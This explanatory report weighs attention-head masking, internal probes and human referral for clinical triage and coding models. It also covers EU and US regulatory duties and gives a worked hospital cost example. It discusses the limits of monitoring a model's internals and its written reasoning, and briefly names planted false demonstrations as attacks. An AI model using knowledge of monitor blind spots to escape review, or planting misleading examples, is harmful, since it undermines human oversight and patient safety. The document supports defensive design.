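Anthropic, which has a large team studying the internals of its Claude models, doesn't rely mainly on tools that monitor a model's internal activity. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This applies directly to a conflict detector, which is one such monitor. The case for relying on a head mask is even weaker, because the evidence on conflicting demonstrations consists of modest gains in four small models.

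Reading the model's written reasoning is not a dependable substitute. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. So a reviewer may be unable to tell from the text which example a model followed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to trigger automatic safeguards or human review, but warns that the limits of many techniques are "poorly understood".

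A system for costly decisions therefore needs a point at which it stops and refers the case to a person. Referral is worthwhile when the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review:

$$(q_m-q_h)\,C_e>C_r$$

Here *q<sub>m</sub>* is the model's chance of being wrong on that kind of case, *q<sub>h</sub>* is the person's chance, *C<sub>e</sub>* is the cost of an error and *C<sub>r</sub>* is the cost of a review. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, the person is wrong 3% of the time and a review takes six minutes, referral is worthwhile whenever an error costs more than about 35 minutes of work.

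The system can also run both the intact and masked models, answer if they agree and refer the case if they don't. The operator then doesn't have to assume that the masked answer is better. But this catches only errors that the mask changes. Suppose the intact model gets 40% of corrupted prompts wrong and the mask corrects 9 percentage points of that. Unless the mask also replaces some of the remaining wrong answers with different wrong ones, the system will answer the other 31% of corrupted prompts incorrectly without a warning.

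Some failures call for referral without any detector, such as an answer outside the allowed options, a response that reaches its length limit, or retrieved records that follow different versions of a guideline. Dropping the examples and asking again makes sense only if the model knows the task from training. In the Hong Kong triage study, the model did much worse without retrieval, so its unaided answer would be a poor replacement for a nurse's.

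The reviewer should see the retrieved records and their dates, because these may show whether the record that conflicts with the others is a mistake or an update. In urgent work, the ordinary procedure should continue while the system abstains, so that a patient doesn't wait for a triage level because two old records conflict.

### What regulators require of an edited model

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as published in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. The provider must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, for example with backup plans. The article sets no numerical threshold and doesn't mention attention heads. A provider that masks heads would have to state the accuracy of the edited model and be able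 to show that the edit didn't make other answers less reliable.

These duties did not yet apply in December 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage. The date for AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices, is 2 August 2028. Providers that follow an official European standard are presumed to comply, but by October 2026 only the quality management standard was available. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment's changes were "more cosmetic than real" and mainly bought time, so operators have little reason to expect lighter duties.

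Editing a purchased system could also change who is responsible for it. An organisation that substantially modifies another company's system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's obligations (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). Whether silencing ten heads counts as a substantial modification depends on whether the original assessment planned for it and whether it affects compliance. A hospital that builds its own triage system from an open model would normally be the provider anyway.

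Article 15 also covers attacks, including inputs designed to make a model fail. A planted false demonstration could be such an input. Jiao and colleagues concede that publishing the locations of vulnerable heads may help attackers design these inputs.

In the United States, the maker of a medical device cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must generally file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule would probably apply to a mask that alters clinical answers. Since December 2022, the law has also allowed makers to use a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the planned changes in advance, and the maker can then make them without a new submission. In its guidance for AI devices, first finalised in December 2024, the agency recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing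 them, and their benefits and risks.

Such a plan suits head masks reasonably well. It could set the maximum number of heads, the selection procedure and the test results needed for release, so the maker could select heads again after an approved model update. US law excludes administrative software, such as billing software, from the definition of a device, so a tool that assigns codes only for billing would usually fall outside these rules. A triage tool probably would not.

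### A worked decision for a clinical coding tool

Clinical coding means assigning standard codes to the diagnoses and treatments in a patient's notes. Suppose a hospital uses an open model with 8 billion parameters to code 2,000 discharge notes a week, with four previously coded notes in each prompt. The thresholds and results in this example are invented, except for the entropy figures.

The hospital first has a coder check 500 stored records, and 13 (2.6%) are wrong. If errors are independent, about 10% of prompts contain at least one wrong example. The hospital then tests an always-on mask against thresholds it set in advance.

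| Check | Threshold | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from one wrong example | At least 5 points, or there is too little to fix | Accuracy falls from 92% to 80% | Pass |
| Gain on corrupted prompts | Clearly above zero | 3 points (95% range 1.4 to 4.6) | Pass |
| Loss on clean prompts | Below 1 point with 95% confidence | 0.4 points (upper limit 0.8) | Pass |
| Response to a correct dissenting example | The model follows it at most 2 points less often | 1 point less often | Pass |
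| Errors across all notes | At least 10 fewer a week | 1 more a week | Fail |

The mask passes the first four checks but fails the last, because it prevents 6 errors on the 200 corrupted prompts and adds about 7 on the 1,800 clean ones. The threshold is set at ten to account for the work of selecting and testing heads again after every update.

The hospital's engineers next train a probe to act as a trigger. It catches 70% of corrupted prompts and flags 10% of clean ones, or 320 notes a week. The engineers compare applying the mask only to flagged notes with sending those notes to a human coder, who takes six minutes per note and makes mistakes on 3% of them. For simplicity, they assume flagged notes are no harder than others of the same kind.

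| Arrangement | Wrongly coded notes per week | Coder time per week |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 184 | None |
| Mask always on | 185 | None |
| Mask on flagged notes | 181 | None |
| Coder handles flagged notes | 151 | 32 hours |

Sending the flagged notes to a coder prevents about 33 errors, compared with three or four for the mask. Each prevented error takes about an hour of the coder's time. Choosing 320 notes at random would prevent about 20 errors, at 1.6 hours each, so the probe makes the review considerably more productive. Entropy would be a much weaker guide. With the midpoint threshold, it would send about 730 notes to the coder, at 1.4 hours per prevented error.

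The hospital should not use the mask, whether always on or triggered. It should use the probe with human review if preventing a coding error is worth an hour of a coder's time. If it can't spare 32 hours a week, it should have the coder handle as many of the flagged notes as time allows and leave the model unmasked.

Either version of the mask would prevent ten errors a week only if about a quarter of prompts contained a wrong example, which would happen if about 7% of records were wrong. The hospital's check of 500 records gave a 95% range of 1.4% to 4.4% for the share of wrong records, so sampling error is unlikely to change the decision.
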